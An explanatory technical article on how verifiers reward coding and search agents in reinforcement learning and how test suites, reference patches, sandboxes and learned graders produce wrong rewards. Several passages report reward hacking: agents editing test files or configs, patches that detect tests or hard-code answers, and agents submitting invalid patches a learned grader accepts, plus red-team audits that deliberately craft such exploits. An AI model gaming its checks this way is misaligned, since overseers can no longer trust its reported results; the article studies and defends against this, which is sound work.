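# Verifiers and reward noise in agentic reinforcement learning

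## What is the reward in agentic reinforcement learning, and how does it reach the model?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Agentic reinforcement learning applies this to a language model whose tasks take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a software project, searching for the answer to a question, or operating a browser. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which chooses each action. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, including all the model's actions and the environment's responses. The *verifier* is anything that turns a finished attempt into a reward, such as a test suite, a string match, a check of the final state, or a second model acting as judge. It usually gives an *outcome reward*, which is a single number for the final result, often 0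 or 1. Some systems add smaller rewards for individual steps.

With an outcome reward, that number is the only information about the attempt's quality that enters the update, and nothing later in the process corrects it if it is wrong.

### One coding task, start to finish

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to train coding agents. The system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. A sandbox is an isolated container with its own files and processes. Each task consists of an issue (a written report of a fault or missing feature), a software repository at a fixed commit, a container image with the necessary software, and a set of tests.

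A worker process picks up the task and starts a sandbox from the image. The model reads the issue and writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This can go on for dozens of tool calls; *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains agents on the same kind of task, stops an attempt at 100 interactions. Each attempt gets its own sandbox because, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL*, an overview for practitioners, attempts that shared one would change each other's files.

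When the model stops, the trainer compares the repository with its starting commit and extracts the difference as a patch. It leaves out test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. It then starts a second sandbox from the same image, restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests, with a limit of 30 minutes. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail or the patch will not apply. If the trainer detects a known type of failure in the grading system, it retries instead of giving a score. Finally, it releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, the part of the system that changes the model's weights.

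The score depends only on the final patch, not on how the model arrived at it. A successful patch earns 1 whether it came from a careful diagnosis or a lucky guess on the sixtieth command, and a patch that fixes nine tenths of the problem earns 0. Training repeats this procedure over many tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, mentions more than 10,000 real-world software-engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks.

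### The contrast with mathematics

Most of the algorithms come from a simpler setting. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a learned reward model scored each solution. Other mathematics training uses a rule instead of a learned reward model. For example, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

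Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, model single-answer training as a decision process with a horizon of one. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one action, the response. They model agentic training as a process with a longer horizon, in which the agent observes only part of its environment's state and each action changes that state in ways the agent cannot fully predict.

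When a grade comes from running tests, it depends on the machine, the network and the installed packages as well as the model's text, whereas a rule that compares two answers gives the same result every time. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, under different execution conditions. These patches are known to be correct, but the verdict changed for 15 of them, 11 when the sandbox blocked outbound network traffic.

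### From reward to update

The basic rule for turning a reward into a change of weights is the policy gradient. In its oldest form, REINFORCE, which Zhang and colleagues give as the foundation of the later methods, it reads

gradient = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(trajectory) ]

where R is the reward, b is a baseline, and π(trajectory) is the probability that the policy produces this trajectory. If the reward beats the baseline, the update makes the trajectory more likely; if it falls short, less likely. A good baseline leaves the average direction of the update alone and makes it less noisy.

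The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum with one term for each token the model wrote and one for each response from the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves a sum over the model's own tokens, with every term multiplied by the same factor, R − b. Trainers therefore mask tool output from the loss, as Wolfe describes for code execution, so that the model does not learn to predict tokens it did not choose.

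*DeepSeekMath* introduced the method that most of this literature uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The policy makes several attempts, the verifier scores each, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards of the group. Amazon's runs use groups of eight. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a successful attempt carries +1.73, including the commands that led nowhere, and every token in a failed attempt carries −0.58, including any good ones.

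These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation. With the sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, they become +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on. In general, if a fraction p of the group succeeds, a success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare results therefore get the most weight: a single success among eight gets +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65. One mistaken reward in an otherwise uniform group is also a rare result, so it gets the same large weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and would give the group with two successes +0.75 and −0.25.

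If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The reward then contributes nothing to the update, leaving at most the penalty that some versions add for drifting from a reference model. The policy therefore learns nothing from a task it always fails, however many attempts it makes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even with a correct verifier and that one popular variant, DAPO, filters them out.

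The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In the example, the two successes get 1.73 each and the six failures get about −0.58 each. Whether the update keeps this balance depends on how the trainer averages over tokens. The original GRPO formula averages within each attempt first, so a long attempt counts as much as a short one. Some implementations average over all tokens at once, and *EviRover* (2026) shows that long trajectories then weigh more. If the failures in the example ran twice as long as the successes, as could happen when an agent gets stuck, their total weight would be double that of the successes, even with a perfect verifier.

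GRPO modifies the plain gradient above by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The clipped ratio comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on.

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function or critic, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Two tokens in the same trajectory can therefore receive different advantages. If one command finds the faulty line of code and the critic's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the tokens of that command can receive a positive advantage even though the attempt later fails. GRPO, by contrast, gives all tokens the same advantage (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026). But according to *DeepSeekMath*, the critic is typically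 about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last one carries a reward. Even so, the critic seems to be regaining favor for long agent tasks. Wolfe quotes the developers of GLM-5.2, who returned to PPO because their system cuts very long trajectories into pieces. Attempts at the same task then yield different numbers of pieces, of very different lengths, which no longer compare well as a group.

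### When the reward is wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong result that the verifier rewards, and a *false negative* is a correct result that it rejects. Both definitions depend on what counts as correct, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice: a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the designer meant to reward reasoning. Similarly, in coding, a test suite that runs properly can produce false positives or false negatives only if the aim is to resolve the issue rather than to pass the tests.

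Youden's index, J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate, combines the two error rates. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and an uninformative one has J = 0. If a verifier rewards 10% of wrong results and rejects 20% of correct ones, a wrong attempt earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8. The gap of 0.7 is J. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.1 that every attempt can expect, so the model receives the true signal scaled by 0.7 (dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor). According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of J determines whether a model learns or unlearns. J does not distinguish between the two types of error, so a verifier with 30% false positives and no false negatives has the same J as one with the rates reversed.

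The calculation also assumes that errors depend only on whether the result is correct. Such errors are *random*. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with *systematic* errors, which depend on some property of the task or the response. A checker that rejects correct answers in a particular format produces systematic false negatives. Tests that are too lenient on certain tasks produce systematic false positives, which recur whenever those tasks are repeated. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on weak test suites, found that the reward for faulty programs was concentrated on tasks that a static check could predict.

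When verifier errors are random, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant through training because the policy's behavior can't affect them. When errors are systematic, the rates change as the policy learns. The false-negative rate falls as the policy learns to avoid the format the verifier wrongly rejects, and the false-positive rate rises as it learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. An error rate measured before training may therefore no longer hold a hundred steps later.

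Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic verifier reward any output that contained a chosen keyword. A model can add a keyword to any output, but it has no similar way to make an unrelated task's tests lenient. *Reward hacking* is the wider term for obtaining reward through a flaw in the verifier or environment without doing the intended task.

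### Where the errors enter

Errors can first enter the reward through the task statement. Formal mathematics gives the clearest example. The proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which deflate them. Similarly, a software issue may omit a requirement that the tests check, and an agent that does exactly what the issue asks will then fail.

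A *reference solution* is an answer or code change (the "gold patch") that is taken to be correct, and people use it to build or check a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were wrong. In mathematics, a wrong reference answer causes the verifier to reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

Errors can also come from the verifier itself, including the code that extracts an answer from the model's text. A string match may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Tests may also check too little. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests. Amazon's system checks before training that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. For two SWE-bench Verified tasks the empty patch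 passed, so an agent that changed nothing would have earned the full reward. This check is easy to run and catches gross faults, but it cannot catch a test suite that rejects an empty patch and still accepts a bad repair.

The environment can make a reward wrong even when the task, reference and tests are sound. In the coding model's training runs behind the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a single misalignment at the sandbox boundary could leave the observations empty for about 40 subsequent steps. A failure after that is no evidence about the model's skill. Such faults can also raise the reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which catalogues reward failures in training a coding agent, found that the grader itself applied the reference patch, with an incidence of 2.5%. If that makes every attempt in a group pass, GRPO gets no learning signal from the task, so the computation is wasted and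 the average reward is inflated.

The last entry point for error is access that lets the agent see or alter what decides its grade. Before *LEGO-RL* added defences, agents reached material that gave away the fix, or changed test files, at rates between 1.9% and 20.5% depending on the route and the setting. The defences included withholding the tests until grading and reverting the agent's edits to them. Unlike errors from the other entry points, such as a broken network connection, these errors result from the agent's own behaviour, so they can become more frequent during training if they earn a reward.

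### What "unstable training" looks like

Practitioners use "unstable" for several different patterns, and telling them apart requires two curves. The first is the training reward, the average reward that the verifier gives, and the second is true performance, the average that a perfect verifier would give. Egashira and colleagues could plot both because arithmetic has exact answers. A team training a coding agent has to approximate the second curve with stricter tests or manual review, which have errors of their own.

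At their mildest, noisy rewards only slow learning, so the model reaches the true performance that clean rewards would have produced, but later. Reward curves are hard to read because they also vary by chance. Amazon's learner usually takes four groups of eight attempts per step. If each of the 32 attempts has a 25% chance of success, the average reward per step has a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. The curve would therefore wander between about 17% and 33% even with a perfect verifier and an unchanging policy.

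In a *plateau*, true performance stops rising. Egashira and colleagues use the word when performance settles below the level reached with clean training. Establishing this requires a clean run for comparison, because otherwise a flat curve may just mean that the model has reached its limit. In a *collapse*, true performance falls sharply and does not recover.

The training reward may also keep rising while true performance falls, which Gupta and Joshi call divergence. Someone who watches only the training reward will mistake this for success. If a team measures true performance on a separate set of tasks, ordinary overfitting to the training tasks could produce the same pattern. If it instead regrades the same attempts that received the training reward, and the regrading is sound, any gap between the average training reward and the average regraded score is verifier error.

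## How do tests grade coding tasks, and how often are they wrong?

Most coding tasks for agents start as a pull request, which is a change that a developer proposes to a software project. A pull request that fixes a reported issue often includes tests, so a pipeline can turn it into a training task without anyone writing a grader by hand. But developers write these tests to check one particular change, not to separate every good repair from every bad one, so the tests reject some correct repairs and accept some incorrect ones.

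### From pull request to grader

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such tasks. The pipeline splits the merged change into a *fix patch*, which repairs the program, and a *test patch*, which adds or alters tests. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and builds a container with a script that runs the tests and reports pass or fail. It then validates the script with two trial runs, much as Amazon's system does. The script must report fail with only the test patch applied and pass with both patches applied. If either run gives the wrong result, an agent revises the script and tries again.

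The tests fall into two sets, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass after the fix, so they check that the issue is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that it broke nothing else. A patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes. In SWE-bench, the model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests.

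Validation runs the tests on only two versions of the program, the unrepaired one and the reference. It doesn't show how the tests would grade any other patch, and an agent nearly always writes a different patch from the reference. Of the 3,973 passing patches that Rajan (2026) extracted from a public training set in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, only 280 matched the reference. Validation also doesn't show that the tests match the task statement, because neither run uses the statement.

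A grader can pass its reference solution and still reject other correct solutions. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reconstructed a grading setup that has no network access and stores only the packages that the reference solution needs. They chose 11 tasks whose reference patch changes a package version, and the reference passed on all 11. They then graded 15 patches that other models had written and the benchmark had already accepted. Six failed because they relied on package versions missing from the store, and all six passed once the researchers added those packages. Because the tasks were hand-picked, 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

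### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan's audit looks for false positives by instructing a language model to pass each task's tests without solving the issue. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the astropy and django projects. For each task, the model sees the issue, the tests that the repair must turn from fail to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It may propose up to three patches, and those it is confident in are run against the real tests in the task's container.

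Patches that pass the tests are then compared with the reference, starting with a text comparison that removes copies of it. Another model then writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The program runs on both the reference and the candidate. Rajan calls a task hackable if any passing patch behaves differently from the reference on at least one input.

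| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Differs on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference withheld (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, but the attackers differ in their ability to find an incorrect patch that passes and in the information they have. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the test suite and the attacker, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. The same attacker can also hack different tasks in different runs. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three.

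The comparison with the reference matters because an attacker that tries to cheat often fixes the bug by accident. When a repair takes two lines, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the repair. Even with the reference withheld, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the reference fix, though the model may have remembered some of them from its training data. The first version of Rajan's paper counted every passing patch as an exploit, which put Sonnet 4's exploit rate at 28.6%. Three of the 14 tasks behind that figure had passed only with the correct fix. The 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi report seems to be this earlier figure.

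The comparison can also overcount hacks, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid solution. This makes the last column of the table useful, since it counts only differences on cases that the issue describes. Rajan also read the differing patches from Sonnet 4 and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a real hack, a rate between the two automatic figures for the same attacker.

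An attack rate shows which wrong patches the tests would accept. But a policy in training normally sees neither the tests nor the reference patch and isn't told to cheat, so the share of rewarded patches that were wrong is more useful for training. Rajan examined the trajectories used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests, so the tests effectively served as the reward. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference and that gave a usable comparison, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes.

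Many of those 169 differences are harmless, such as a different order of output. A model reviewed each case against the issue and classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. A second model classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong, plus 32 others. The estimate is therefore 6.4% if both models must classify a fix as wrong, and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The same procedure gave 5.4% on trajectories from R2E-Gym, another training set, and a somewhat different procedure gave 2.3% on a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

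These percentages give the share of rewarded patches that are wrong. Youden's index uses the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that get a reward. Calculating that rate from these percentages also requires the policy's success rate. Suppose 6.9% of rewarded patches are wrong and the tests never reject a correct patch. If 600 of 1,000 attempts earn a reward, about 41 wrong patches pass and 400 fail, so the false-positive rate is about 9%. If only 100 attempts earn a reward, about 7 wrong patches pass and 900 fail, so the rate is under 1%.

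Estimates also depend heavily on the standard of proof. Rajan cites TestJack, an audit method that generates extra tests for each passing patch and keeps those that the reference solution passes. It refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark. On the same benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%. The two audits examined different models and attempts, but most of the gap probably comes from what they count as wrong. A generated test can require a detail of the reference solution that the task didn't specify, and so reject a correct patch. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it differs from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agree, and treats the result as a lower bound.

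Some of the wrong patches detect the test, for example from the particular values or random seeds it uses, and behave correctly only then. Others store the expected answers instead of implementing a general method. Seven of the nine confirmed cases in Open-SWE-Traces are incomplete repairs that handle what the tests check but miss another case in the issue. The other two belong to tasks whose tests check only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch can earn the full reward without addressing the issue at all. Only the patches that detect the test or store its answers look like cheating. An incomplete repair can be an honest attempt, but if it passes the tests, it earns the same reward as a complete one.

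Models should pass hackable tasks more often, so public results offer a check on an audit like this. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But an attacker can only hack a task whose tests it can pass somehow, and such tasks are also easier to pass honestly, which could explain some of the gap. When Rajan compared hackable tasks with others that the attacker could also pass, one run's flags could no longer be distinguished from random ones, although a modest effect remained after pooling three runs (p = 0.014).

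### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's audits mainly concern the opposite error. In the first, at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of these tasks.

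The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, is a test that requires a specific implementation detail. One task is to show Python type hints in the diagrams that pylint generates. The tests import a helper function by the name the original developer gave it, `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses a different name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check functionality that the description omits. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library sympy fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

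The 59.4% figure comes from a sample of tasks chosen because models failed them. Tasks whose tests reject correct work are overrepresented in such a sample, since even a strong model fails them. The 82 flawed tasks found make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is probably higher because the other 362 tasks will not all be sound. The sample is also little use for estimating false positives, because strong models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests. SWE-bench Verified still had these flaws after three experts had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks to screen out bad ones.

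A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 for closer study. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents explored each repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. The second review, by five engineers per task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks among them.

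"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests are too lenient as well as those whose tests are too strict. The engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. So the 30% is not a false-negative rate, and it does not mean that 30% of the tasks are impossible. The best model OpenAI mentions passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If only 531 tasks are sound, as the agents found, that model passed at least 56 broken ones.

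A model can pass a task with overly strict tests by guessing the hidden detail or remembering it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task doesn't explicitly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning the release in which the parameter appeared. During training, a test like this produces a systematic false negative for every attempt that lacks the detail. If one attempt in a group of eight happens to include it, only that attempt is rewarded, and as the group's single success it gets a large advantage of +2.65. The update then favors recall or guesswork over the other seven attempts, even though they did what the issue said.

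### When the same patch gets two verdicts

A *flaky* test can both pass and fail on the same code, for instance because it depends on timing, a random number or a remote server. According to earlier research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026), between 2% and 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. This range applies to failures in software under active development, not to grading verdicts, and a benchmark should have fewer flaky failures if its makers have screened the tests.

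To measure how much grading verdicts vary between runs, Ding and colleagues took 1,929 evaluations of patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the archive of a self-improving coding agent. They ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. Only two evaluations, both for the same task, gave differing verdicts across the three runs with four processors. Reducing the processing power changed the majority verdict for those same two evaluations and no others.

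Verdicts shifted more when something around the tests had changed. In 23 cases (1.19%) all six new runs disagreed with the archived verdict. Seven of these followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach. The last seven had no identified cause and disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs on a second machine. Using rebuilt container images changed 16 majority verdicts (0.83%). This fits what Yan and colleagues saw at Amazon, where most of the changed verdicts on reference patches came from blocking the network. Simply running a grader twice on the same machine would catch few of these errors. (Crashes of the sandbox itself are the subject of a later section.)

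In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Pro, the study also used 112 officially rejected patches as a control. Nine of them (8%) passed every run in every configuration, contradicting the official verdict. The cause is unknown. The official rejections may have been wrong, or the new runs may have been too lenient.

A patch must pass every test, so flakiness mostly hurts correct patches. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at random, a correct patch fails about 9.5% of the time. A wrong patch benefits only if every test that should catch it happens to pass. These failures vary randomly between attempts, but the single unstable task in the rerun suggests that they are concentrated in particular tasks.

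Running the reference patch several times before training finds many of these tasks if the rule for keeping a task is strict. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries failed reference runs up to ten times. If one success in ten runs were enough to keep a task, a task whose reference patch passes only 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of being kept.

### Filtering out bad tasks

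Audits by engineers are too slow for training sets with tens of thousands of tasks, so the Qwen Team built a judge. The judge is a language model working as an agent inside the task's container, where it can read files, run commands and inspect the tests. It assesses whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. The team compared several versions of the judge with human labels.

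| Version of the judge | Clarity: precision / recall | Alignment with tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, majority of 3 votes | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, majority of 5 votes | 97.2% / 89.6% | 72.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, majority of 3 votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| the same, with worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| the same, with examples and the reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

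Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. On these measures, the judge makes few errors about clarity. Alignment is harder to judge because the judge has to infer from source code what the tests cover. If "positive" means that the tests match the instruction, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks that the best version of the judge labels positive still have a mismatch.

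The team also ran one of its models several times on each task in SWE-rebench, a public collection, and sorted the tasks by how often the model succeeded. Tasks the judge labeled low-quality were far more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. Trainers who treat a task's failure rate as its difficulty will therefore collect broken tasks in the "hard" part of their data. In GRPO, there is no learning signal when all eight attempts in a group fail, so such tasks mostly waste computation. They do direct harm on the rare occasions when an attempt passes for the wrong reason.

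To test the filter, the team trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without it. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering but doesn't show why it works. Removing bad tasks makes the rewards more accurate, but it also removes many groups in which every attempt fails and is wasted, so either effect could explain the improvement. SWE-bench Pro is also an imperfect measure because of the problems OpenAI found in it. The filter screens tasks before training begins, so the team uses a separate monitor, described in a later section, for shortcuts that appear only in an agent's behaviour.

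### Repairing the tests

Discarding a task also discards the work that went into building it. The alternative is to write better tests, and the obvious way to do that at scale is with a language model. Rajan tried this on tasks that had accepted a wrong patch, giving the model the exploit and asking it to write a test that would catch it. A program then ran each new test on the reference patch, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed. Those that Rajan examined closely had plain mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. If such tests were added to a training environment, the task would reject every correct patch.

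Having a second model check the new tests did not solve the problem. When this judge said that a test blocked an exploit, Rajan ran the test on both the reference solution and the exploit. Of the 61 claims that could be settled this way, 31 were right. In the run where tests were not first checked against the reference solution, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Even among tests that had passed the reference check, 16 of 42 claims were wrong because the exploit also passed the test.

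Tests become much more useful when a program enforces that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data. Like the original validation, however, the rule can miss a test that rejects correct patches, because it adds only one patch to the two versions that validation checks. Ding and colleagues suggest running the new test on patches that the benchmark has already accepted, which takes some computing time but needs no new labels. Correct patches that fail the new test then show up before training starts.

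Repairing tasks by hand also leaves some of them exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 engineer-hours. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version, making one attempt per task with only the information an agent gets and another with the tests as well. For 23 of the tasks, at least one attempt produced a confirmed exploit.

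Another approach is to train the model that writes the tests. This matters most when an agent writes tests to check its own patch, since a misunderstanding of the issue will tend to appear in both the patch and the tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates faulty variants of an agent's patch and keeps only those that the official tests reject. The agent is rewarded for the share of faulty variants that its test catches, and loses some reward if the test accepts a bad patch or rejects a good one. On issues held out from training, the precision of its tests rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. Most of the patches the tests accepted were therefore still wrong, so the tests can't be the only source of reward, but they can help choose among several attempts. When choosing from eight patches, the trained agent picked a correct one on 50.5% of issues, up from 33.5%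 before training, partly because it also wrote more correct patches.

### Replacing the tests with a model

A learned verifier grades attempts without running tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read an entire trajectory and output "yes" or "no" for whether it resolved the issue. The reward is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", a number between 0 and 1. This works for tasks without a usable test suite, and it can rank two attempts that both pass or both fail the tests. But the model learns from trajectories labelled by tests, so it picks up errors from those labels and adds its own.

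The paper compares two early versions of such a verifier. When used to pick the best of several patches, they raised a coding agent's success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, training improved smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses every attempt's score, so the researchers measured two more properties. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It differed by 0.095 between the two versions. The second is calibration. If a version is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. The better version had about a third of the other's calibration error. Because the versions differ in both properties, comparing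 them cannot show which difference caused the collapse.

The final model combines both kinds of evidence. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus the learned score, and one that fails earns just the score, with a deduction of 0.5 if it was unfinished. A pass therefore never ranks below a failure, and the learned score affects the ranking only among attempts with the same test result. Training with this reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with tests alone. Training with the learned score alone improved faster at first but ended with a weaker result. When every attempt in a group passes, the group has no effect on training with tests alone. With the combined reward, the whole signal in such a group comes from the learned score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. In the paper's comparison of verifiers,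 the final model has an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 depending on the agent, so when it compares a correct attempt with an incorrect one, it ranks them in the wrong order roughly one time in four.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the container from training. One model predicts what the agent's commands would print, and another predicts the report of the final tests and derives a reward of 0 or 1 from it. The second model is also given the reference patch. This makes repositories that are hard to install usable, and the researchers collected tasks from 3,763 repositories. But the predicted rewards are less accurate than real test runs. Measured against those runs, the larger version of the reward model has an accuracy of 77.0%, a precision of 78.0% and a recall of 80.7%. These figures imply that it passes about 27% of the patches that the real tests reject and rejects 19%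 of those they accept, which gives a J of about 0.53. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the smaller version, which supplied the reward in training. Both values measure agreement with the tests, so they don't account for errors in the tests themselves.

Training with this reward still raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, as graded by real tests, from 52.0% to 55.0%. But it worked only when the reward model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In a separate comparison on a small training set, leaving out the reasoning lowered the reward model's accuracy from 71.2% to 57.8%. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning with a version that gave its verdict directly, the agent's attempts became much shorter after about 20 training steps, because the agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

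## How are answers to search tasks graded, and where does the grading fail?

A search agent queries a search engine, reads some of the results and writes an answer. There are no tests to run on that answer, so the verifier must compare it with a stored reference or have a model assess it. According to *Deep Research*, a survey of such agents (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), evaluators mostly grade short answers by matching them against a reference, and grade long reports on accuracy, citations, coherence and coverage of key points.

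### Comparing the words

*Exact match* gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes superficial differences, typically in capitalisation and punctuation. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for training in which a question can have several references and the answer need only match one.

*Token-level F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If G is the set of words in the answer and T the set in the reference, then

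P = |G ∩ T| / |G|,  R = |G ∩ T| / |T|,  F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "14 March 1879" and the answer is "15 March 1879", two of the three words match, so P, R and F1 are all 0.67.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
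| 14 March 1879 | March 14, 1879 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 14 March 1879 | 15 March 1879 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| United States of America | the US | yes | 0 | 0 |

Exact match fails on the first date because the words are in a different order. F1 ignores order but weights every word equally, even though a single wrong digit makes a date wrong. Neither method matches an abbreviation to its full form.

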